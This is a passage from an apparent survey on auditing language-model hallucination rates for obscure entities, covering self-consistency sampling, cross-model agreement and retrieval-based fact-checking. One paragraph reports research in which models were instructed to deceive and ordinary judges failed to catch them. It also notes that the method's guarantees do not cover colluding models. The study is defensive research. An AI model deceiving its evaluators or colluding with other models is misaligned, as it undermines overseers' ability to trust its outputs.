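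Sometimes the assumptions produce an impossible result. Gemma-4-12B answered questions about 36% of the invented athletes and 19% of the obscure ones. The formula implies that it gave false answers about 46% of the obscure athletes, more than twice the share it answered questions about. Either the samples are too small or the model treats the two groups differently. An auditor would need to test it on more athletes of both kinds to find out which.

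## Does a model's disagreement with itself reveal its errors?

A model that makes up a fact may give a different answer each time. An auditor can therefore ask for a deputy mayor's birthplace ten times, in separate conversations so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. If the model gives three different towns, some of its answers must be false, and the auditor can tell this without knowing where she was born.

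Methods based on self-disagreement treat variation between a model's answers as a sign of guessing. They work if the model's guesses vary and its correct answers don't. Guesses about rare entities often vary, but some are as stable as the model's answers about well-known facts.

### Measuring the spread

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) developed an early way to check long answers for self-disagreement. They had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style articles, mostly about people, and then write each one 20 more times at a higher *temperature*, a setting that makes word choice more random. In the most accurate variant, a language model compared each sentence of the original article with the 20 new versions. The sentence's score was the share of versions that didn't support it, so a sentence giving a birth year that only two versions supported would score 0.9.

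Human checkers found that 73% of the 1,908 sentences were at least partly false. Each article's average sentence score had a correlation of 0.78 with the checkers' ratings, and the correlation was 0.76 when the method used only four new versions. But the researchers chose subjects from the longest fifth of the Wikipedia articles in the source data, to avoid very obscure ones. The study therefore doesn't show how well the method works on rare subjects.

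In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) ask the model a new question about each fact in its answer instead of having it rewrite the whole text. If an answer states that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006, the new question asks for the years. A reply of 1978, 1986 and 2022 shows that one of the two lists is wrong. This method takes fewer requests and identifies the doubtful fact, though it detected errors in the GPT-3 articles somewhat less well than SelfCheckGPT did.

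For short answers, a common measure is *semantic entropy*, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced. The auditor first groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose six of the ten answers name Leeds, three name Bradford and one names York. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers named the same town and 2.30 if they named ten different ones. Grouping by meaning matters because the model might phrase the Leeds answer in six different ways. Counting those as six separate answers would raise the entropy to 1.97.

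The grouping rule can still count a difference in detail as a disagreement. "Leeds" entails "Yorkshire", but "Yorkshire" doesn't entail "Leeds", so these answers go into separate groups even though both may be true.

### Errors that a model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong birthplace every time, the entropy of its answers is zero, just as it would be if the model gave the right one every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a *self-consistent error*. For each question, they recorded the model's answer with randomness turned off, then drew 15 more answers with some randomness. They counted an error as self-consistent if the recorded answer was wrong and all 15 others had the same meaning as it. If any of the 15 differed in meaning, they counted the error as inconsistent.

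Nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, were tested on science and trivia questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. If newer models follow the same pattern, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of their errors.

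The researchers then compared several ways of detecting errors by their AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Detection method | Science: inconsistent errors | Science: self-consistent errors | Trivia: inconsistent errors | Trivia: self-consistent errors |
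|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy detects inconsistent errors well but self-consistent errors no better than chance. The second result follows almost directly from the definitions, because a self-consistent error has the lowest possible entropy and so can tie with a right answer but can't score higher. Its 0.52 on self-consistent errors is slightly above the expected limit of 0.5, probably because the researchers calculated entropy from ten answers but classified the errors using 15. The trained classifier held up best, but it needs access to the model's internals and answers already marked right or wrong.

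### How often stable answers are wrong

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three people on a graduate course collected the answers by asking a model each question 50 times. The questions were graduate-level science problems with four options and competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers, so none tested knowledge of rare entities.

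Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one. The rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the most common answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across models and question types. On the science questions, the largest model reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed with each other less often but were slightly more accurate.

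The multiple-choice format may have caused some of this false agreement. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer stayed the same for only 35% of questions, which suggests that it had partly been choosing by position. Agreement was a better guide on the mathematics problems, where the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999. A question about a birth year is more like those problems because it also has many possible answers.

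Repeating a question word for word can also make a model look more consistent than it is. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the prompt instead, for example by reordering the answer options. They call it *prompt multiplicity* when individual answers change with the prompt but overall accuracy stays about the same. On a medical test, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both got about 35% of questions right, but reordering the options changed the first model's answers on 61% of questions and the second's on 31%. An auditor who estimated error rates from inconsistency would have wrongly concluded that the first model made about twice as many errors.

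Ganesh and colleagues conclude that methods such as SelfCheckGPT detect consistency rather than correctness, but their results support a weaker claim. On two of their three main benchmarks, a method adapted from SelfCheckGPT gave significantly different average scores to right and wrong answers. The exception was a test built around common misconceptions, on which most of the models' errors were stable. The benchmarks were also multiple-choice, were run on older open-weight models, and didn't focus on rare entities.

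In most of the tests, models answered from memory. When the researchers gave them passages retrieved from Wikipedia, accuracy improved, but some errors that had been stable began to vary because different wordings of a question retrieved different passages. An auditor testing a chatbot that searches the web may therefore be measuring variation in the search results as well as in the model.

### Why guesses about rare entities can be stable

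Repeated sampling should reveal errors best when the question gives no clue to the answer. A deputy mayor's name doesn't suggest a year of birth, so a model that has to guess may choose a different year each time. But a name can suggest a nationality, and a model that relies on that clue can give the same wrong answer every time.

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) found some wrong guesses that changed with the wording of a prompt and others that persisted across wordings. They tested GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, all now very old, by giving them unfinished sentences in several wordings and recording the three most likely completions of each. For Sonar Kollektiv, a little-known record label from Berlin, GPT-2 XL proposed Russia as the place of origin in only one wording. For an invented person named Serok Nuvrome, it proposed Ukrainian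 citizenship in six.

To test whether the name caused such a guess, the researchers asked the model which country the name was common in. If the guessed country was among the ten most likely replies, they attributed the guess to the name. Other stable guesses came from the wording of the prompt. GPT-2 XL gave Canada as the citizenship of Balo Windhair, an invented person, and it tended to give the same country when the sentence began with "He" or "She" instead of a name.

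A famous namesake may have the same effect. GPT-2 XL consistently gave philosophy as the field of Nina Schopenhauer, an invented person, perhaps because of Arthur Schopenhauer. *RPDR* (2026) also warns that models tend to confuse facts about rare entities with facts about popular ones. A model could answer all ten times with the birth year of a better-known person who shares the deputy mayor's name.

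Both kinds of guess occur in these examples, but the examples don't show which is more common, because Saynova and colleagues used stability to sort them. A stable guess may also be right. Most people with Japanese names may well be Japanese, but a model that relies on the name will be just as consistent when it wrongly calls a Brazilian councillor of Japanese descent Japanese. Sampling will therefore probably catch more invented birth years than invented nationalities.

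Stable guesses are a problem partly because models don't always abstain when they lack information. *CoLoTa* (2025), which tests reasoning about little-known entities, found that stronger models such as OpenAI's o1 answered questions about these entities almost as often as questions about popular ones, but less accurately.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores on three small, older models, partly using tests from *HalluLens*. Scores that measure contradictions between sampled answers were useful on short questions drawn from Wikipedia, but they were worse at predicting whether a model would accept an invented entity as real. This may be because a model can be as consistent when it makes something up as when it abstains.

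The ranking of the 46 scores on one task also barely predicted their ranking on another. For a given model, the average rank correlation between tasks was only 0.09 to 0.13, so a score that works well on famous people may not be the best choice for local officials.

### Contradictions that prove an error

Disagreement can sometimes prove that a model is wrong. If a model gives ten answers about where a deputy mayor was born, and six name Leeds, three Bradford and one York, at least four are false, because only one birthplace can be right. If the most common answer appears an average of seven times out of ten across many officials, at least 30% of all the answers are false. The share of false answers could be as high as 100%, because the most common answers may be wrong too.

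Yes-or-no questions allow a similar check. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, pair each claim with its complement, so exactly one is true. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, for example, must be wrong about one. The researchers credit this check to earlier work on single models and extend it to errors that two models share.

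Suppose an auditor asks a model about 100 officials whose birth years the auditor doesn't know. For each official, the model judges separately whether the person was born before 1960 and whether the person was born in 1960 or later. It accepts both claims for 12 officials, rejects both for eight, and accepts exactly one for the other 80. For each of the 20 officials where it accepted or rejected both, one verdict is wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts (10%) are wrong. For each of the other 80, the verdicts are either both right or both wrong, so the error rate could be as high as 90%.

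The check misses errors when the model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those verdicts are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues point out that a model trained to answer such pairs consistently will rarely contradict itself, however many errors it makes. The lower bound can then be close to zero even for a very inaccurate model.

The models in the study tended to answer "yes" too often, so they accepted many contradictory pairs. Those verdicts were wrong, but they may be better evidence of a habit of agreeing than of how often a model would state something false in a biography.

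For obscure subjects, the auditor may not even know that exactly one claim is true. Take the claims that the Dock Hill miners' strike began before 1920 and that it began in 1920 or later. If there was no such strike, both claims are false, and the number of wrong verdicts changes:

| Model's verdicts | If the strike happened | If it never happened |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both claims | 1 wrong | 2 wrong |
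| Accepts one claim | 0 or 2 wrong | 1 wrong |
| Rejects both claims | 1 wrong | 0 wrong |

Suppose a model rejects both claims about each of 100 strikes that never happened. Every verdict is right, yet the auditor's calculation would put the error rate at 50% or more. Counting only the pairs in which the model accepts both claims avoids this mistake. But if the test mixes real and nonexistent entities, the share of false claims the model accepts can still be lower than the auditor's supposed minimum, because there are more false claims than pairs.

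Both claims can also be true. A councillor who lost a seat and won it back may have taken office both before and after 2010, in which case a model that accepts both claims is right.

The minimum estimate of error from repeated sampling is safer when an entity may not exist, since every birthplace given for an invented person is false. It fails if two real people share the name, because Leeds and Bradford could then both be reasonable birthplaces to give.

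### From a ranking to an error rate

An auditor with one day in the county archive could use entropy to decide which claims to check first. This only requires false claims to score higher than true ones often enough to save time. But the auditor can't calculate an error rate from the ranking alone, because even a good ranking doesn't show how many claims are false.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are. It compares one wrong answer with one right answer, so it can be 0.88 whether 5% or 50% of the answers are wrong. A high correlation doesn't mean that scores are error rates, either. The article scores in SelfCheckGPT would correlate just as well with human ratings if every score were halved.

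Setting a cut-off doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the auditor flags every claim with an entropy above 0.5. On well-known officials, whose details are on record, this flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. On obscure officials, it flags 30% of all claims. If the cut-off works equally well on both groups, the error rate for the obscure officials, *e*, satisfies

0.8*e* + 0.1(1 − *e*) = 0.3

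which gives 29%. But if more of the model's false claims about obscure officials are stable guesses, the cut-off might catch only 50% of them. Replacing 0.8 with 0.5 gives an error rate of 50%. The flagged share is 30% in both cases, so the auditor can't tell them apart without checking some claims about obscure officials, including claims that the model repeated every time.

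## Can several models check one another when nobody knows the answer?

If a model names Leeds as a deputy mayor's birthplace every time, asking it again won't expose a mistake, but asking another model might. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between two models' self-consistent errors, the wrong answers each model gives repeatedly, so some mistakes that repeated sampling misses will show up as disagreements between models. An auditor with several models can also try to estimate each one's error rate from how often they agree, without knowing any of the answers.

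The calculation assumes that models make mistakes independently. But they often make the same mistakes on exam-style questions with known answers. Few studies have tested whether they also do so for rare entities.

### Inferring error rates from agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of several observers, such as doctors examining the same patients, when nobody knows the right answers. An auditor can apply this method to models that judge whether claims are true.

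In a simplified version, each model is as likely to be wrong about a true claim as about a false one. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two models. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, the share of claims on which they agree is

a₁₂ = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

which rearranges to

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Three models give three equations of this kind, enough to find all three error rates. Suppose models A and B agree on 74% of claims, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2e)² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64 for model A, so its error rate is 10%. The same steps give 20% for B and 30% for C.

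The auditor must assume that the models are usually right, because error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% would produce the same agreement as rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The full method also allows a model to have different error rates on true and false claims. It starts with a guess about which claims are true, such as the majority verdict, and estimates each model's error rates against that guess. It then gives more weight to the models that seem accurate, revises the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle.

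Independence here means independence given the truth: one model being wrong about a claim must not make another more likely to be wrong about it. Two accurate models can still agree often because both are right. Suppose three models are all wrong about the same 20% of claims, and each independently gets 12.5% of the rest wrong. Each model's actual error rate is 30%, but any two agree on 82.5% of claims, so the formula estimates an error rate of just under 10%.

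Gorbett and colleagues tested the method on claims with known answers. Two models can't both accept more false claims than the more accurate one accepts, so that model's estimated error rate should be an upper limit on the errors they share. The shared errors exceeded that limit in 132 of 379 comparisons between models' yes-or-no verdicts. This happened most often with claims about whether a film review was positive, in 51 of 78 comparisons.

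### Weighting models by how well they reject wrong answers

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers*, introduced an early method for scoring answers without a key, called FEWL. It compares an answer with those of one or more reference models and gives more weight to the references that seem to know the subject:

1. The reference models answer the question, for example what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds.
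2. A language model writes deliberately wrong answers, such as that the seeds are poisonous, and a correction of each.
3. Each reference model's weight depends on how much closer its own answer is in meaning to the corrections than to the wrong answers.
4. The answer under test scores higher the more it resembles the weighted reference answers. It loses points if it also resembles the references' answers to similar questions, because it may then be vague or a common misconception. For example, "red, green and blue" is right for computer screens but wrong for traditional painting.

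On 940 questions, with GPT-4 as the reference, FEWL scored a correct answer above a wrong one 73% of the time. Comparing each answer with one from GPT-4 did so 66% of the time, and chance would give 50%. To save time, the researchers used several answers from one reference model in this test, so it provides little evidence about combining different models. In another test, with three reference models, FEWL ranked five older models in the right order. But the most accurate, which got 30% of the questions right, scored 0.04, so an auditor can't read an error rate from the score.

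The method's theoretical guarantee also assumes that, once the best available answer is known, the tested model's answer does not help predict a reference model's answer.

Even if that held, FEWL would probably work poorly on obscure facts. If the deliberately wrong birth year for the deputy mayor were 1930, the correction would be that she was not born in 1930. A reference model's wrong answer of 1968 would fit that correction as well as the right year would, so the weights would not favour the model that answered correctly.

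### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a technique from economics called peer prediction. Each round involves two of the models under test, a "source" and a "target", and another model, the "expert", which can be much smaller. The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer, then reads the source's answer and estimates it again. The source's score for the round is

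log(probability after reading the source) − log(probability before)

Suppose the expert gives a 10% probability to the target's answer, "Leeds", and raises it to 40% after reading the source's answer. The source scores ln(40/10), or about 1.39. If the expert had lowered the probability to 5%, the source would have scored about −0.69. Every model takes turns as source and target, and its final score is its average score as a source.

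The idea is that someone who knows the answer to a tricky question can often predict the mistakes of less informed people, but not the other way round. Qiu and colleagues show that if all the models start with the same expectations about one another's answers, no model can gain by being dishonest while the others are honest. If their expectations differ, this still holds approximately when the group is large and varied enough.

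In experiments with about 37,000 questions on 85 subjects, from mathematics to law, larger Llama 3.1 models received higher scores. The researchers also instructed some models to deceive. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold. Training on scores from an expert with 135 million parameters restored most of the accuracy that a model with 8 billion had lost when the researchers trained it to deceive.

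The scores are relative, so they can rank models but can't show how often any of them is wrong. The theorems also don't cover models that collude. An auditor of rare entities faces the further problem that the method rewards honest answers, which can be false. If every model has learned the same wrong birthplace, stating it helps the expert predict the other answers and earns a good score. A model that alone gives the right birthplace may gain little, because its answer doesn't help the expert predict the others.

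### How often two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett and colleagues call it *false agreement* when two models both accept a false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of false claims. A modest correlation of 0.3 between their errors adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7 percentage points, for a total of 3.7%. The second model therefore catches 90% of the first one's errors if they are independent, but only 63% at this correlation.

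The formula covers only false claims, so the reliability of a claim both models accept also depends on what share of all claims is false. Suppose the two models jointly accept 80% of true claims and 3.7% of false ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, about 0.5% of the claims they both accept are false. If 600 are false, as might happen with obscure officials, the figure is 6.5%. Agreement between the same two models becomes weaker evidence as entities get rarer, even if the correlation doesn't change.

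### Evidence that models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one set, compared with 33% by chance. On the other set, which covered 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

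These shared errors distort evaluations that use one model's answers as the key. The judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake, so it overstates the accuracy of weaker models. It understates the accuracy of stronger models because it marks down correct answers to questions it gets wrong. Judges that read retrieved evidence rely less on their own memory but have other weaknesses.

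Newer models also share errors on a specialised subject. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without web access. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, below the 90.5% that Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved alone. If the models had made their errors independently, the majority would have been right on about 98%, given their individual accuracies.

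Manrique and colleagues add that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer but voting can't recover it. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would give at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair because they referred to a document the models had not seen or to a court ruling made after their training.

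Adding more models therefore helps less than an auditor might hope. A panel's *effective votes* are the number of independent judges that would provide as much information. For k judges with an average correlation of ρ, a common formula is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges had only about 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would reach 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

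Choosing models from different developers may not prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models from five families, using classifiers that judge claims from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but false agreement was almost as common across families (8.9%) as within them (9.8%). With another type, it was slightly more common across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an auditor would do better to measure a pair's shared errors on claims with known answers than to assume that models from different developers make different errors.

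Models can also share errors in numerical answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme values. If models all overestimate a village's population, averaging their answers will not remove the error.

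A second model is still useful for deciding which answers to check. On exam, trivia and mathematics questions, *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one model's probabilities to measure how surprising another model's answer was. This separated right from wrong answers better than measures of the answering model's own uncertainty that required similar computation. Semantic entropy did better still, but required at least ten times as much computation per question.

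### A minimum that needs no answers

Auditors can prove that two models share some errors without knowing which claims are true. Gorbett and colleagues do this by giving both models the same pairs of complementary claims. If both models accept both claims in a pair, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. The fraction of pairs where this happens is the *consistency floor*, a lower bound on false agreement that requires no assumption about independence.

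Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false in each pair, and both models accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, and in the other four, both reject it. False agreement is 10%, but the floor is only 6% because it leaves out the four pairs where neither model contradicts itself. Gorbett and colleagues call these four *shared flips*.

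With a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the floor detected between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in their written verdicts, depending on the dataset. On simple facts, such as which country a city is in, less than 3% of what two models jointly accepted was false. On three other tasks, which involved reading a passage or a film review, between 8% and 37% was false, and the floor could prove only 2 to 11 percentage points of that.

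Collecting more unlabelled verdicts would not reveal the errors that models share. Gorbett and colleagues prove that such verdicts can't show whether two models that agree are both right or both wrong, so without further assumptions, every claim on which they consistently agree could be false.

### What changes when entities are rare

Exam questions and film reviews reveal little about whether models share errors on rare entities, where shared errors could be either more or less common. If only one web page gives the deputy mayor's birth year and it is wrong, every model that has learned the year will repeat the mistake. If no model has learned the year, each may guess a different one, and their disagreement will show that they are guessing.

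Some evidence suggests that models' guesses about rare entities scatter. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted false answers by whether they followed an association the model had learned about the subject. For the least popular subjects, 94% of all answers were false and followed no such association, and 1% were false and followed one. *DECK* (2026), which classifies errors by how consistent and confident a model is, found that scattered guesses were the most common kind of error on rare entities in PopQA, at 38% to 50% for three models. Both studies looked at models individually, so neither shows how often different models make the same guess.

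Models can also guess the same wrong answer. The models in *DECK* sometimes repeated the most common answer to a type of question, such as "politician" when asked for an occupation, and two models could easily share that habit. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), about 40% to 70% of wrong answers named an entity more popular than the correct one, such as a better-known film director. Models that fall back on famous names have fewer to choose from, so they are more likely to pick the same one. But when the correct answer is obscure, almost any wrong answer will be more popular, so the figure doesn't prove that fame caused the mistakes.

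Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *Shared Imagination* that models often agree even about things that don't exist. The thirteen models they tested, which are now old, wrote multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts and marked one option as correct. Models answering these questions chose the marked option 54% of the time, against 25% by chance. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models, so obvious clues in the wording probably don't explain the result. An open question about a birth year offers no options to choose from, which should make this kind of agreement less likely.

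Two studies come closer to testing several models on obscure subjects. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four models from different companies ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, many of them little known. All four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions, and 44% of these unanimous errors were about whether a script was used for religion. An ambiguous question could produce such errors as easily as a shared false belief. The models' patterns of error across the ten kinds of question were very similar, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.98, but this doesn't show how often two models were wrong about the same script. Because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, the test also can't show whether the models would give the same wrong answers to open questions.

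Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models to write out full academic references. Works cited by at least three models were real 95.6% of the time, so models seldom invented the same reference. The figure was 88.9% for works that one model repeated when given the same prompt again. But agreement probably favours famous works. The real works that each model named had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model. Naser also checked only whether the works existed, not whether models agreed on false details about real ones.

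A direct test would be to ask several models open questions about entities at different levels of popularity and count how often their wrong answers match. The auditor would have to choose the entities, because models choosing their own subjects rarely pick the same obscure ones. When Saeed and Razniewski had three models write encyclopedias from the same starting point, only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three.

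Until someone runs such a test, an example can show why it matters. Suppose an auditor asks two models for the birth years of 1,000 local officials, and both models answer every question. For each of 100 officials, both models learned the year from the same web page, and ten of those pages are wrong. For the other 900, each model guesses independently among 45 plausible years, so the two choose the same year about 20 times. The table also shows the results when a third model has read the same pages and guesses the same way.

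| | Two models agree | Three models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the right year | 90 | 90 |
| Learned the same wrong year | 10 | 10 |
| Guessed the same year | 20 | fewer than 1 |
| Share of agreed years that are false | 25% | 10% |

The two models disagree about the remaining 880 officials, so at least 880 of their 2,000 answers (44%) are false. This minimum holds even if the models' errors aren't independent. The real error rate is 89%, because when the models disagree, both guesses are usually wrong. Requiring a third model to agree removes nearly all the lucky matches, but adding more models trained on the same pages would not remove the ten errors that came from those pages.

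## How does checking claims against retrieved sources work, and where does it fail?

Models that learned a wrong birth year from the same page will agree on it, so an auditor eventually needs evidence from outside the models. Software can search for that evidence and have a judge check each claim against it. The share of claims that fail this check is certain to equal the error rate only if the search finds support for every true claim and for no false one. Both conditions are harder to meet for rarer entities.

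Take two sentences that a model might write about the deputy mayor: "She was born in Leeds in 1961 and worked as a librarian before winning a council seat in 2011. She is a tireless champion of local parks." The check has four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into claims. There are four here: her place of birth, her year of birth, her former job and her election. The model drops "tireless champion" as opinion, and replaces "she" with the deputy mayor's name and town so that each claim makes sense on its own.
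2. For each claim, the software queries a search engine or a fixed collection such as Wikipedia and keeps the most relevant passages.
3. A judge reads each claim alongside its passages and gives a verdict. The town's website mentions the library job and a list of results confirms the election, but nothing turns up about her birth.
4. The software divides the number of supported claims by the total, which gives 2 ÷ 4, or 50%.

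### From Wikipedia to full documents

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced an early version of this method in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, all of whom had Wikipedia pages, and paid freelancers to check each claim against English Wikipedia, marking relevant claims as supported or not supported. A system's score was the average share of supported claims in its biographies, leaving out abstentions. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71%. When two freelancers labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system.

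Checking one biography cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also tested language models as judges. They report that the automatic scores came within 2 percentage points of the human ones, but no single version of the judge was that close for all three systems. One version was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT but by 9.9 for Perplexity. Another version judged individual claims more accurately but gave a worse total for ChatGPT, because most of its mistakes were in the same direction and didn't cancel out.

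A method called SAFE, published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, so it could also check claims about people who have no Wikipedia page. For each claim, a model writes five search queries, reading the results of each before writing the next, and then gives a verdict. It sees only snippets, the few lines of text that a search engine shows for each page.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticised how SAFE splits text in *VERISCORE*. SAFE turned one statement about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, including that the house "is a place". Trivial true claims like this lower the error rate by adding to the denominator. If a model wrongly calls a house one of the world's best museums, the error rate is 100% when that is the only claim, but 25% if the splitter adds three trivial true ones. VeriScore extracts only claims about specific events or states that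 someone could check. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

VeriScore also began with three verdicts: supported, contradicted and inconclusive. People who labelled 320 claims using search results found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. Three people labelled 50 of the claims, and all agreed on 82% of them. Because the search results contradicted so few claims, Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single "unsupported" label for their later experiments. The models they tested as judges had also done worse with three labels than with two.

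For the HalluHard benchmark, Fan and colleagues built a judge that reads whole documents, including PDFs. The models under test had to cite a source for each claim, and the judge checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. The judge gets five search results at a time, opens at most two web pages and one PDF, and decides whether to search again, for up to five rounds. It then reads the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in total, and gives its verdict. If it can't decide, it passes the claim to a model with its own web search.

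Reading the documents matters because a model can cite a real paper for something the paper doesn't contain. On research questions, GPT-5.2 with thinking and web search got the reference wrong for 6.4% of claims, but the judge found that the source didn't support the content of 51.6% of claims.

To test the judge, two postgraduates extracted and checked about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. This took around ten hours, because they had to understand the papers first. The table shows how often they agreed with each other, and how often three automatic judges matched the verdicts they agreed on.

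| Comparison | Is the reference correct? | Does the source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Fan and colleagues' judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

On a sample of this size, the new judge's lead over SAFE is about seven claims. Many of the remaining disagreements were about strictness. The judge rejected one reference because the article ended on page 645, not page 644. The two annotators also differed on whether a source must use the same terms as the claim.

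None of these figures shows how well the methods would work on the deputy mayor. Everyone in the FActScore study had a Wikipedia page, and the HalluHard claims came with references to look up. Song and colleagues' raters worked from search results the software had already retrieved, so their agreement shows only that they interpreted the same evidence the same way. If the search had returned a page about the wrong person, they could all have agreed on the wrong verdict.

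Planting known errors is a more direct test. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, altered details such as names and dates in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, then had a model with web search check the details. It caught 81% of the 904 planted errors but also rejected 16% of the unchanged details. At those rates, a text with 10% of its details wrong would appear to have 22% wrong. Because the passages came from Wikipedia, evidence about them was unusually easy to find.

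### Details that the search misses

A snippet may leave out the sentence that settles a claim. In one HalluHard example, a model cited a physics review for a claim about a rare particle decay. SAFE received only snippets about the review's general subject and rejected the claim, while the new judge found the relevant discussion in the full text. Missing context explained about half of the cases where the new judge was right about a claim's content and SAFE was wrong. Fan and colleagues warn that an ambiguous snippet can also make a false claim look true.

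This problem is probably worse for rarer subjects. A film star's year of birth may be repeated on hundreds of pages, so a snippet is likely to include it, but a deputy mayor's year of birth may appear only in a table near the end of a long PDF. Reading whole documents helps if the search finds the right PDF and the software picks out the right passage. Looking further down the search results helps less, because lower results are less useful. In Song and colleagues' study, the first result supported or contradicted the claim 36% of the time, and the last 13%.

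The judge's instructions also affect how it treats evidence it can't get. For legal claims, Fan and colleagues told their judge to count a citation as a hallucination if it couldn't verify that the source existed, but not if a technical problem stopped it from opening the page. The judge rejected a citation to a real 2003 court decision because it couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers online. A citation to a hard-to-reach document can therefore be counted as a hallucination if the search fails, but not if the website does.

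### Pages about someone else

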